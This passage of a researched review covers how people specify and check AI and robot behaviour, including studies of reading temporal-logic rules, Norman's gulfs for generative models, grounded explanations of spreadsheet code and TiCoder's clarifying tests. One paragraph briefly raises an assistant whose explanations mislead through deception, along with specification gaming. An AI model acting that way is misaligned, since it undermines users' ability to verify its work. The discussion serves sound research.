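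The researchers also tested three formats for the specifications: symbolic formulas, English translations with one condition per line, and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The English version shortened the articulatory distance because readers did not have to remember what the symbols meant. The semantic distance stayed the same, since readers still had to work out what the conditions together would allow on a particular map.

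More complex specifications did not significantly lower accuracy either, though accuracy trended slightly downward. All the specifications were simple compared with what most mobile robots would need.

### Drawing the paths

If people approve bad rules because they stop at one winning path, making them explore more paths might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this with 55 people, most of them from the general public, who each judged ten rules. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". As in the example above, the rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

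A control group only answered the questions. The other participants, split into two groups, also had to draw paths on the map. They had to draw three paths that satisfied a rule and won before calling it valid, or one path that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. In one group, software checked each path against the rule and rejected those that broke it, and participants could give up on a question after three failed attempts in a row. The other group got no such feedback.

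| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group did better than chance, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. Each had only 13 to 15 people, because the scores exclude eight who had given up on the task and four whom the researchers had asked to think aloud. A rough calculation from the table puts the effect of drawing with feedback between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 16.

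In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rule they were supposed to satisfy. Some were off by a single time step, and others ignored whole conditions. But drawing correct paths did not always lead to correct answers. When a rule was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had evidently understood the rule well enough to draw three winning paths that followed it, but missed that a path could follow the rule and still lose. Hurley and colleagues thought drawing might have focused people's attention on too few of the possible paths.

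One participant described a better method, which was to imagine the robot trying to get caught. If it could not, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the objective in time. Searching for failures this way is more like auditing than programming, and both research teams suggested studying whether training in auditing or compliance would help.

Feedback may also make the task less confusing or frustrating. Of the fourteen people who described it that way afterwards, only one was in the group with feedback.

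### Comparing 45% with 65%

The experiments differed in too many ways for the two scores to show that people had become better at the task by 2024, or that the new training had helped.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 62 | 43 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
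| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Participants scored about 12 points above random guessing in 2023 and 15 points above it in 2024. The three-answer format used in 2023 was also stricter, because a person who realised that a rule was bad but chose the wrong reason got no credit, whereas the same person would have been right in 2024. But the 2024 rules were longer, which may have made that test harder. Leaving out the people who gave up probably raised the 2024 average.

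Affirmation bias also did not clearly reappear in 2024, when a rule's validity had no significant effect on whether people judged it correctly. The analysis covered about 430 judgements, compared with 1,860 in 2023, so it could have missed a moderate bias. Having to draw a losing path may also have changed how people searched. As in 2023, participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

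### From the game to real operators

Hurley and colleagues argued that if people cannot reliably check a goal as simple as winning a small game, they will probably do worse with goals such as completing a task safely. They considered an accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most practical uses. Siu and colleagues were more cautious about applying their figures to real robots. They noted that real operators know their systems and have some idea of how often a specification is wrong. Operators may also lose their jobs or injure someone if they approve a bad specification, whereas the participants only missed a small payment.

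The researchers also made the rules in the 2024 game harder to read than necessary, writing them as grid coordinates so that the task would not be trivial. A rule to reach the goal and always keep a certain distance from opponents would have been easy to judge, because it uses the same concepts as the goal. In the example above, "X < 4 OR X > 6 OR Y > 2" means "keep away from the opponent", but a reader needs the map to see that. The results therefore apply more to specifications with a long semantic distance than to formal logic in general. Engineers can shorten that distance by using a better vocabulary, although specifications that software learns from data often consist of numerical limits like these.

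A more basic difference is that the goal in the experiments was fully defined. The researchers needed an exact definition of winning to mark the answers, and with that definition a computer could have checked every rule. Human judgement matters most when nobody has stated the whole goal, as with the household robot that woke the baby. A parent reading that robot's specification would have had to notice that it contained no condition about noise. The game did not test whether people can notice a missing requirement, and in an experiment that did, it would be hard to decide which answers were correct.

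### What machines can check

Formal specifications are still useful, because software can process them however badly people read them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) gives STL formulas for 24 dangerous motorway situations from an international standard for automated driving, such as another car cutting in too closely. With these formulas, software can search driving records for the situations, or look for simulated traffic in which a car's controller gets into one. In the researchers' tests, the formulas detected nearly all the disturbances in a set of driving data.

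Formulas also need testing. Early versions in the same work did not require the situation to start safely, so most of the formulas were trivially true for some records, including those in which the vehicles started in danger. Reimann and colleagues described STL as readable for humans, but they built a debugging tool to help them get their own formulas right.

STL can also measure by how much a robot satisfies a rule. Suppose a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from people. If its closest approach on one run is 1.3 metres, its robustness score is 0.3. A run with a closest approach of 2.5 metres scores 1.5, and a run that breaks the rule has a negative score. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that computes these scores for simulated robots. Two robots may succeed equally often while one keeps much closer to the limit. Researchers who run a robot from hundreds of starting positions cannot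 watch every run, but they can use the scores to choose which to watch.

This is a good defence of formal specifications for verification, but people still have to do the validation. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that if software mistranslates a request, the planner will "faithfully optimize for the wrong task". Somebody therefore has to inspect both the formula and the objects that the software has matched to the user's words in the robot system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026). Hurley and colleagues cited the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not mistakes in implementing them. If so, better verification will prevent few of those accidents unless people also get better at checking requirements.

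### Other tests of readers

No later experiment appears to have repeated the task of judging everything a specification allows. Studies of easier tasks suggest that people can do considerably better when the language is more limited or the question is narrower.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people without training in logic ask how a simulated self-driving car behaves. Users choose a starting situation, a final situation and a condition in between from drop-down menus. The software turns these choices into temporal logic and finds matching video clips. After about ten minutes of training, 38 people answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched menu choices to clips or descriptions. On four of the questions, about 90% of the answers were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. However, participants only had to recognise what a query described, not work out whether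 it also allowed something they would not want.

In contrast to the 2023 result, presentation mattered in some studies. Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, ran two experiments with 216 people in total. Participants found ready-made patterns for common requirements easier to understand than LTL formulas. These patterns replace the logic with a small set of familiar forms, whereas the text format in the capture-the-flag experiment kept every condition of the original formula.

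But people also misread specifications that look like ordinary English. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues asked 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, whether diagrams of a system's behaviour satisfied requirements written in restricted English. Participants with no training in the language got 75% right and those with some training got 79%, where guessing would give 50%. For a few diagrams, fewer than one in five answers were correct.

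Part of the difficulty came from phrases with more than one reasonable meaning. In this language, "once R becomes satisfied" refers only to moments when R changes from false to true, so it does not cover a system in which R is true from the start. In NASA's FRET, "upon" does cover that case. An engineer who has learned one language could easily misread the other.

Some recent work measures something other than whether people read specifications correctly. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), a study of a robot that sorts blocks, surveyed 25 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but left out those who scored poorly on the objective questions, so it cannot show how many people would have trouble with the specifications. In another study, 17 participants rated how well program specifications generated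 by the tool *SpecSyn* (2026) helped them understand a program. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding, given how confident the capture-the-flag players were in their wrong answers.

Better tests and training may be coming. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) sets out a plan to test engineers and language models on formal specifications. One specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory. In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) describe a browser game in which a wizard can cast a spell only when a temporal formula is true, so players have to learn to read the formulas. The researchers have not measured how much players learn.

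Both research teams also suggested showing people examples of what a specification allows. Hurley and colleagues proposed that software could pick out paths with low robustness scores, because these only just satisfy the rule and may be edge cases. This might not expose the flaw in the ten-step rule. On the losing path, the agent stays in its corner, well away from the opponent, until the clearance requirement expires. It therefore satisfies that requirement by a wide margin, and its score does not reflect the later collision.

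Siu and colleagues suggested asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one, which might also reduce affirmation bias. Software could look for a path that only one of the two rules, ten-step or 30-step, allows, much as Roy and Huang's learner does with candidate formulas. Any such path would bring the agent too close to the opponent after step 10, and the operator would only have to say whether that was acceptable.

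## Asking a generative model for a result

A generative model, an AI system that produces text, images, code or other material from a description, accepts ordinary sentences, so its users don't have to learn a formal language such as the temporal logic used to specify robot tasks. In a drawing program, a person builds a picture from many operations, such as drawing a line. With an image generator, the person describes the finished picture and the model determines how to make it. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025; first version released in 2023) examines what happens to the gulfs of execution and evaluation when users state an outcome and leave the operations to the machine.

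Temporal-logic formulas and queries in the database language SQL already let people state the outcome they want. A planner reports an error if its formula is incomplete, but a generative model will usually produce something even when the request is vague.

### A request for a to-do app

Terry and colleagues follow a user who asks a coding assistant to "Write me a TODO app". The request doesn't specify the programming language, the devices the app should run on or nearly any of its features. The researchers divide the interaction that follows into three kinds of alignment, or agreement, between the user and the AI.

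Specification alignment is agreement on what to produce. The assistant might reply that it will write a JavaScript and HTML app that lets people add and delete items. A user who also wants due dates can then ask for them. Sometimes the user has to adjust instead, such as when the assistant warns that it cannot write in the requested language.

Process alignment is agreement on how to produce the result. An assistant asked to build an app might name the code libraries and coding style it will use. The user may object to a library or want to write part of the app to learn to program.

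Evaluation alignment means helping the user judge the result. The assistant could run the app in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the computer), add comments to the code, or draw a diagram of its structure. Verifying the app is easier than understanding it, because a user can check that items appear and disappear on request without being able to read the code.

If a wrong attempt has only minor consequences, as with a short program, it may be quicker to generate a first attempt and correct it than to discuss every detail beforehand. But Terry and colleagues want the user to confirm the specification in advance when the AI's actions are expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo.

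### Three gulfs in place of two

Each kind of alignment implies a gulf for the user to cross.

| Gulf | What the user has to do | Original gulf | In the to-do app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Convey the outcome and learn what the AI can do | Execution | Say which features it needs |
| Process | Control and follow how the AI works | Both, but mainly execution | Choose or reject a library |
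| Validation | Verify and understand the result | Evaluation | Find out whether deleted items stay deleted |

(The name "validation gulf" is a little confusing, because it covers what engineers call verification as well as validation.)

The first and last gulfs closely resemble the original pair. The process gulf is the larger change because it separates how a system reaches a result from the result itself. A user may need to see both. On China Airlines Flight 006, the control wheel showed that the autopilot was reaching its limit while the aircraft was still nearly level.

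Users can find it hard to follow a generative model's process because these models often work quite unlike people. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so the user has no ordinary half-finished sketch to correct. Terry and colleagues suggest giving users a "surrogate process", a simpler account of the work that they can edit, even if the system constructs it afterwards.

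Norman expected good design to bridge his gulfs, but Terry and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely bridge the ones they describe for sufficiently advanced AI. A very general system may have more uses than it could explain to a user, even experts cannot fully interpret a large neural network, and some results may be too hard for any person to judge.

### Where interface design meets AI alignment

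Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems produce the outcomes people intend without harmful side effects. Like interface designers, they study how to specify a goal, keep control of a system and evaluate what it does. They have mostly worked on the model, for example through instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow instructions. An interface designer might instead address the same specification gulf by having the system ask the user a question.

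Terry and colleagues argue that the two fields can use each other's methods. For example, alignment researchers have proposed training AI assistants to help people evaluate the output of other AI systems one part at a time. A person judging a novel might read summaries of what happens to each character. The proposal is about helping people give feedback during training, but the same help would be useful to someone who had asked for the novel.

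The paper covers only one side of alignment, the needs of a person using an AI directly for a particular goal. It deliberately gives little space to safety, malicious or deceptive AI, and specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions in a way nobody intended. This affects the paper's own suggestions, because the assistant's statement of what it will build, its comments and its explanations all come from the system the user is trying to check. If they are wrong, whether through error or deception, they could make a bad result more convincing. Running the app is safer evidence because it does not rely on the assistant's description.

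### Turning code back into an instruction

One way round this problem is to have ordinary software, not the model, describe the model's code. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) did this with a Microsoft Excel add-in in *What It Wants Me To Say*. Users typed a request, and Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, turned it into a short Python program that the add-in ran without showing it to them. A separate program then translated the code into numbered steps in plain English. Users could edit the steps and send them back as a new request.

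In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts. One column gives each astronaut's total hours in space, and another lists the astronaut's missions, separated by commas. She asks the add-in to "calculate average mission length". To count the missions, Codex writes code that counts occurrences of "STS", which appears in the names of Space Shuttle flights. Astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle have a count of zero, so their cells in the new column are empty.

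Other cells contain errors that look plausible. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Russian Soyuz, so his average per mission is 3,307 ÷ 2 = 1,653.5 hours. The code finds "STS" once in his list and gives 3,307 ÷ 1 = 3,307. The journalist might never question that number. But the second step beneath her request reads "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions", which reveals the mistake for every row. She changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one, and runs it again.

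Liu and colleagues call this technique grounded abstraction matching. They use "abstraction matching" for the problem of finding words, at the right level of detail, that a system will turn into the intended action. The steps are "grounded" because they correspond to the code that ran and to something the user wanted to do. They narrow the gulf of evaluation by showing what the system did with the request, and the gulf of execution by giving an example of how to ask for that action.

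An explanation that users understand is not always a good command for the model. The add-in uses "text" instead of "string", which is precise to a programmer but would puzzle many spreadsheet users. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so a request for "the item in position 1" could fetch the second item. The add-in therefore adds 1 to such numbers before displaying them and subtracts 1 before sending them to Codex.

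For the steps to teach users how to phrase requests, sending them back unchanged should give the same result. Liu and colleagues tested this on 126 requests adapted from an online forum and 191 from their own user study, and the results matched about 85% of the time. In the other cases, the add-in gave users an example that did something different from the program it described.

### What the user study found

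Half of the study's 24 participants used this add-in. The other half used a version that gave general help with writing requests but did not describe the code. It prompted them to break the task into steps, say what form the answer should take and avoid relying on background knowledge. Each participant had to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans teams had won, then calculate astronauts' average mission times, then identify houses that met three conditions.

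| | With grounded steps | With general help |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for all three tasks | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Requests per person, Super Bowl task | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Requests per person, astronaut task | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Requests per person, house task | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Times people built on a partial answer | 19 | 7 |
| Times people broke the task down themselves | 1 | 13 |
| Times people added code-like symbols or words | 23 | 39 |

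Everyone completed all the tasks. The differences between the groups in time, number of requests, workload and ease of use were not statistically significant, but the groups did differ in how they revised failed requests. In the house task, Codex often tested only one or two of the three conditions. People who could see the steps were more likely to recognise this as a partial answer and add to it, while the others tended to rephrase the whole request.

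In the Super Bowl task, Codex was asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and it sometimes counted the games played in the city instead. The answer was a single number, so users could not detect the error from the answer alone. One participant said they saw the cause immediately because a step mentioned the "Host City" column, and they redirected the system to the column of winners.

These results support using grounded steps to diagnose errors, but not to work faster. They are fairly weak evidence that people understood the system better, because the researchers relied on what participants said while working and in interviews, and did not test whether they could predict what the system would do. The two researchers who classified the revisions initially agreed on only 57% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The tables had about 25 rows, few enough to check by eye, so the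 steps might matter more in a larger spreadsheet. Codex was also much weaker than current models, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Participants quickly picked up phrases from the steps, such as "select rows where". To that extent, the add-in narrowed the gulf by moving the user towards the system. Liu and colleagues warned that other products might each teach a slightly different "dialect", making them confusing to use together.

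### Not knowing what to ask for

Grounded abstraction matching is for people who know what they want but need the words for it. The journalist could correct the second step because she knew what an average was. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) addresses people who have a goal but have not worked out what would satisfy it. It argues that interface designers had largely taken for granted the stage of Norman's theory in which a person forms an intention. Designers can provide a button for bold type without considering why someone wants bold type, but when a system accepts any request, users have to decide what the request should contain.

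The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. It consists of three gaps:

- **The capability gap.** The user does not know how to turn the goal into a task for the model. Someone who wants two pages cut to one may not have thought about what to keep.
- **The instruction gap.** The user does not know how to word the request, and small changes in wording can alter the output considerably.
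- **The intentionality gap.** The user has no clear idea of what a good result would contain, and therefore cannot tell whether the model could do better.

People normally discover many of their requirements by doing the work. Most people can make a peanut butter sandwich, for example, but describing every step without making one is surprisingly hard. A person who hands the work to a model misses those discoveries. Repeated attempts can reveal some of the missed requirements, but people tend to fixate on the first solution they see. Subramonyam and colleagues feared that users would polish a mediocre first draft and never consider a different kind.

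*Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 457 papers on interactive systems and proposed another gulf, the gulf of abstraction. Hollan also co-wrote the 1985 paper that introduced the original gulfs. The new gulf is the mismatch between how a user thinks about information and how the system represents it. An "overshoot" occurs when the system works at too high a level for the user's needs, as when a summary is so short that the reader has to go back to the documents. An "undershoot" occurs when the system works at too low a level, as when a language model produces pages of text and the reader has to extract the main points. A mismatch can also occur at the same level of abstraction, because two summaries of the same length may concentrate on different things.

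### One toast, three explanations

Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of asking a model to "Write a toast for Taylor". A better request would say that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring, and ask for a warm toast of about five minutes with some humour and a reference to golf. Suppose Taylor's friend sends the short version and receives a minute of cheerful remarks about hard work and well-earned rest. The draft reads well, so she changes a few words and delivers it at the party, where it falls flat because it could have been about anybody.

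The original gulfs can partly explain this failure. Forming an intention is one of Norman's stages of execution, and the friend never formed one more definite than "a good toast". But the usual ways of bridging the gulfs would not have helped her much, because she had no difficulty operating the system or reading its output.

The gulf of envisioning explains more. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish the intentionality gap from the gulf of evaluation, which they say comes from unclear feedback. Here the feedback was clear, but the friend had nothing in mind to compare the draft with, which explains why she accepted it. Fixation explains why she changed only a few words. The gulf of envisioning also suggests other remedies, such as asking who will be in the audience or showing her several quite different drafts. The addition is useful, although it expands a stage that Norman had already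 identified. It is also still a theory, because Subramonyam and colleagues drew on existing research and examined the features of existing tools, but did not test whether those features helped people envision a better result.

The gulf of abstraction fits the example less well. The draft was too general, but it was not an overshoot because the friend did not have a more specific toast in mind. The term would apply if she had wanted the story of Taylor's worst round of golf and received generalities, but so would the older term "semantic distance". Min and colleagues equate the two when they discuss the expert who typed "dw" to delete a word. Their model moves the stages of forming an intention and evaluating the outcome into the new gulf, and users cross the semantic distance in those stages.

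Min and colleagues identify a difficulty that the older account did not foresee, describing a language model's level of abstraction as a moving target, which makes it harder for users to build a stable idea of the system through practice. The command "dw" always deletes a word, so the expert could learn it once and stop thinking about it, but a request to "make it warmer" might add one kind phrase to a toast today and rewrite the whole toast tomorrow.

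### Goals that form during the exchange

The idea of a gulf suggests that people already have an intention before they try to carry it out. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged this view of human action around the time Norman was developing his theory. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The report became a book in 1987, and Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of cognitive science.

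The photocopier's designers had assumed that people act by carrying out a plan, so a system could help by recognising that plan. Suchman argued that plans are necessarily vague because nobody can foresee every circumstance in which they will act. People use plans as one resource among others, and afterwards describe what they did as if it had followed the plan. They understand each other by noticing and repairing misunderstandings as they go, which the photocopier could not do because it did not take account of the particular situation.

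Suchman opens by comparing two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, waves, stars and whatever else he meets. He can point to his destination at any time but cannot describe his course. She held that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, even when the person has a plan.

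This objection applies more strongly to specifying steps than to specifying outcomes. The Trukese navigator improvises his route, but he knows where he is going. Similarly, someone who asks for a to-do app and lets the model choose the operations has specified the outcome but not the steps. The objection challenges the idea of a gulf between goal and machine only if it also applies to outcomes.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) extends it by reviewing 198 AI systems for writing, coding, design and similar work, and classifying what each assumed about the details a user leaves out. Taylor's toast can illustrate how the three possibilities call for different responses.

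| State of the missing detail | In the toast | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained: any reasonable choice will do | The friend does not mind how the toast opens | Choose an opening and let her edit it |
| Underexpressed: the user has an answer but has not conveyed it | She knows that Taylor hates jokes about age | Ask her, or propose an interpretation for her to correct |
| Indeterminate: the user will form an answer during the exchange | She cannot say whether it should be funny or moving until she sees both | Show her contrasting drafts |

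In the last case, the user does not yet have a preference for the system to discover, so a question such as "Should it be funny?" helps the user form one. In the case before it, the same question collects a preference the user already has.

Ram and colleagues found that a large share of the systems they reviewed involved indeterminate and underconstrained requests. The most common pattern, however, was translation, in which the user states an outcome and the system converts it into parameters or instructions. They concluded that designers usually try to work out how to express an outcome, not whether the user has formed one. Almost none of the systems distinguished a tentative preference from a firm decision.

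The review cannot show how often people lack a settled goal, because it classified the assumptions built into systems, as their designers described them, and did not observe users. It also covered only open-ended tasks, where unformed goals are likely to be common, and left out tasks with a right answer fixed in advance, such as the journalist's request for an average.

### How far Norman's cycle can answer

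In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman wrote that in some activities "goals are forgotten, discarded, or reformulated", and that the results of one action direct the next. His example is a man reading at dusk who forms the goal of getting more light only when the page becomes hard to see. Other goals arise by chance, as when someone passes a new café and decides to try it. On this account, the friend reads a draft, realises that she wants something funnier, and starts the cycle again with a better goal. She still has to cross a gulf of execution to make each request and a gulf of evaluation to judge each draft.

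This answers the objection that the theory requires a finished intention at the start. It also fits much of what Suchman says about adjusting to circumstances. But although the cycle includes changes in goals, it doesn't explain how an exchange with a machine causes them. In the last stage, the user compares the outcome with the goal, and she learns less from that comparison when the outcome has helped form the goal. If the first draft is funny, the friend may decide that she wanted a funny toast and conclude that the model did well, when a moving draft might have persuaded her that she wanted a moving one.

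Ram and colleagues warn that, over repeated exchanges, users can come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. They call the result an "induced" intent. Few of the systems they reviewed kept a record that would help users tell whose idea was whose. One exception was CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks which parts of a developing idea came from the person and which from the AI.

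## Clarifying a code request with tests and formal properties

A request to a model to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers is ambiguous, though the person making it probably thinks it is clear. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reasonable program returns [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one 2, and another returns [1, 3, 4], removing every number that repeats. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this request to illustrate the intent gap, the mismatch between the behaviour a user has in mind and the behaviour of the finished code. A human programmer would ask which was meant, or would know from the context. A language model tends to follow the patterns in its training data, and the code it writes looks right under either reading.

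The intent gap spans both of Norman's gulfs. The user has not made clear which reading of the request is right, and cannot easily tell from plausible code which one the model chose. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the gap is as old as programming but matters more now that models write code faster than people can review it. The proposed remedy, intent formalization, automatically translates a user's informal intent into specifications that software can check. Only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so the method depends on asking questions the user can easily answer.

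### From a test to a proof

These specifications range from a single example to a complete description of the program. The table gives examples, mostly for the interpretation of the request in which the program drops every repeated number.

| Specification | Example | How software checks it | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that input | One input |
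| Postcondition | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | Checks each result as the program runs | Every input the program receives |
| Full specification with a proof | Conditions that fix the whole result, in a language such as Dafny | Proves that the program always meets them | Every permitted input |
| Specialised language | The exact format of a network message | Generates the program from the specification | Every permitted input |

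A postcondition is a statement that must hold after a program runs. It often comes with a precondition, which defines the inputs the program has to handle. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that code meets its specification. As an example of the last row, Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translated the English documents that define internet protocols into a specialised language. Other software then generated provably correct code for reading 20 standard message formats.

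A team can write a few tests for the parts of a request that are most likely to be misread, and proofs for the parts where a failure would do serious harm.

Software can also test a general property on many generated inputs without proving it. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an AI agent that infers such properties from existing code and looks for inputs that violate them. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, and people then checked those bugs by hand. For a program that removes duplicates, one such property is that running it a second time changes nothing. Testing this property would expose some bugs, but it holds for both readings of the request, so the test could not show which one the user meant.

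### Choosing the question

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft began developing in 2022, uses tests to find out what the user meant. It works in six steps:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. The system runs every test on every candidate.
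4. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the expected output is right.
5. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the program need not handle that input. After a yes or no, the system discards the candidates that disagree.
6. The system repeats steps 4 and 5 up to a set number of times, then shows the user the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

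Suppose the model's candidates for "remove duplicates" represent four readings of the request.

| Reading | Result for [2, 1, 2] | Result for [3, 1] | Result for [2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep first copies | [2, 1] | [3, 1] | [2] |
| Keep last copies | [1, 2] | [3, 1] | [2] |
| Drop every repeated value | [1] | [3, 1] | [ ] |
| Return sorted unique values | [1, 2] | [1, 3] | [2] |

The system first asks whether [2, 1, 2] should give [1, 2]. If the user says yes, only the second and fourth readings remain, and the system asks whether [3, 1] should give [1, 3]. A yes means the user wants the distinct values sorted, and a no means the user wants to keep the last copy of each value. If the user says no to the first question, the system asks whether [2, 2] should give [2]. A yes means the user wants to keep the first copy of each value, and a no means the user wants to drop every value that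 repeats.

TiCoder scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group of candidates by the size of the larger. With one candidate for each reading, the first question scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1, the maximum. The question about [2, 2] would score only 1 ÷ 3 if asked first, because three of the four programs return [2]. A test on which all the candidates agree scores 0. It doesn't help the system choose which program to discard, but the user may still want to keep it as a test.

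The temporal logic learner's distinguishing queries work similarly, but that learner lists every formula up to a certain size, whereas TiCoder has only the programs and tests that the model wrote. Suppose the user wants unique values in descending order, which none of the four programs produces. The user truthfully answers no to the first question and yes to the one about [2, 2], and receives the program that keeps the first copy of each value. Given [1, 3], that program returns [1, 3], but the user wanted [3, 1].

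A second version of TiCoder asks the user to supply the correct output if the expected one is wrong. For the input [2, 3, 1, 2], the four programs return [2, 3, 1], [3, 1, 2], [3, 1] and [1, 2, 3], so one answer is enough to tell them apart. The user who wanted descending order would answer [3, 2, 1], which no program returns, so none of the four is right. However, this version gives the user more work and more chances to make a mistake.

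### The TiCoder studies

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) compared both versions with an assistant that asked no questions. Six of the 15 participants came from industry and nine from universities, although Lahiri describes them all as professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. For every task, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to identify the correct program or say that there was none.

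The assistant that asked no questions showed all five programs. The other two first asked the participant about two tests, and correct answers narrowed the five programs to three or four.

| | No questions | Yes or no | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

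The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only for the yes-or-no version. Both versions significantly reduced participants' reported workload, and neither significantly changed the time they took.

One task shows why supplying outputs was harder. Participants wanted a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that output accepted it. Half of those who had to fill in the output themselves wrote 3. This mistake makes the system discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a question. They also warned that some participants might have accepted 3 if the test had listed it as the output.

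The tests also seem to have helped people think about the task. Another function had to find the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants who saw no tests had trouble even asking what this meant. One could ask only by inventing an example, whether 1, 2, 4, 1 would give 1 × 2 × 4.

The study was small, and its conditions suited TiCoder. The researchers chose the tests so that each would catch one or two of the faulty programs. They also answered questions about the tasks, so that participants would know what they wanted before judging the code. The results are therefore good evidence that tests help people recognise a correct program, but weaker evidence about whether users can resolve an ambiguity they have not noticed.

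A larger experiment tested seven language models on 591 programming problems, with a program with access to the correct solution standing in for the user. On the larger set of problems, GPT-4-turbo's first answer was correct 69.8% of the time. After one yes-or-no question, the top-ranked program was correct 80.7% of the time, and after five, 83.1%. Supplying outputs raised this to 85.7%. The model's 100 candidates included a correct program for only 86.9% of the problems, so questioning could not have raised accuracy above that.

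The paper's summary gives an average gain of 45.97 percentage points within five questions, but its detailed results work out at about 33.5 points when the user supplies outputs and 26 when the user answers yes or no. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledged that even these are upper limits, because the simulated user never made a mistake. The number of questions is less of a concern, since in the first account of TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the system needed an average of 1.7 questions on one set of problems and 1.5 on the other to find a test that the simulated user approved.

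These models are now old, and current ones would write far fewer faulty programs for such short tasks, so there is less need for tests to filter out bugs. Tests are still useful for clarifying a request, because even a better programmer cannot tell from the request which of the four lists the user wants.

Later research has not settled how best to question users. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests asking for feedback where the expected behaviour is ambiguous and keeping the answers with the tests. It also calls for comparing targeted questions with having the user approve every test. Lahiri notes that generating many candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs. Most programming also involves changing existing software, so a user who asks to "handle the empty list" also wants other behaviour left alone, without saying so. A few tests of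 the new behaviour would not show whether something else had changed.

### Too weak or too strong

A postcondition can cover inputs that no one thought to test, but it can be too weak, admitting programs that the user would reject, or too strong, rejecting programs that the user would accept. The same postcondition can have both faults.

Suppose the user wants to keep the first copy of each value, so [2, 1, 2] should give [2, 1]. The next table shows the results of testing four postconditions on that output and on four wrong ones: [1, 2], [2], the empty list and the unchanged [2, 1, 2].

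| Postcondition | Accepts [2, 1] | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No number appears twice | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| Each number in the input appears exactly once, and no others appear | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| The same, in order of first appearance | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| The same, in increasing order | No | 3 of 4 |

The first two postconditions are too weak for this user. The second would be exactly right for a user who did not care about order. The last is too strong because it rejects the correct output, and also too weak because it accepts [1, 2].

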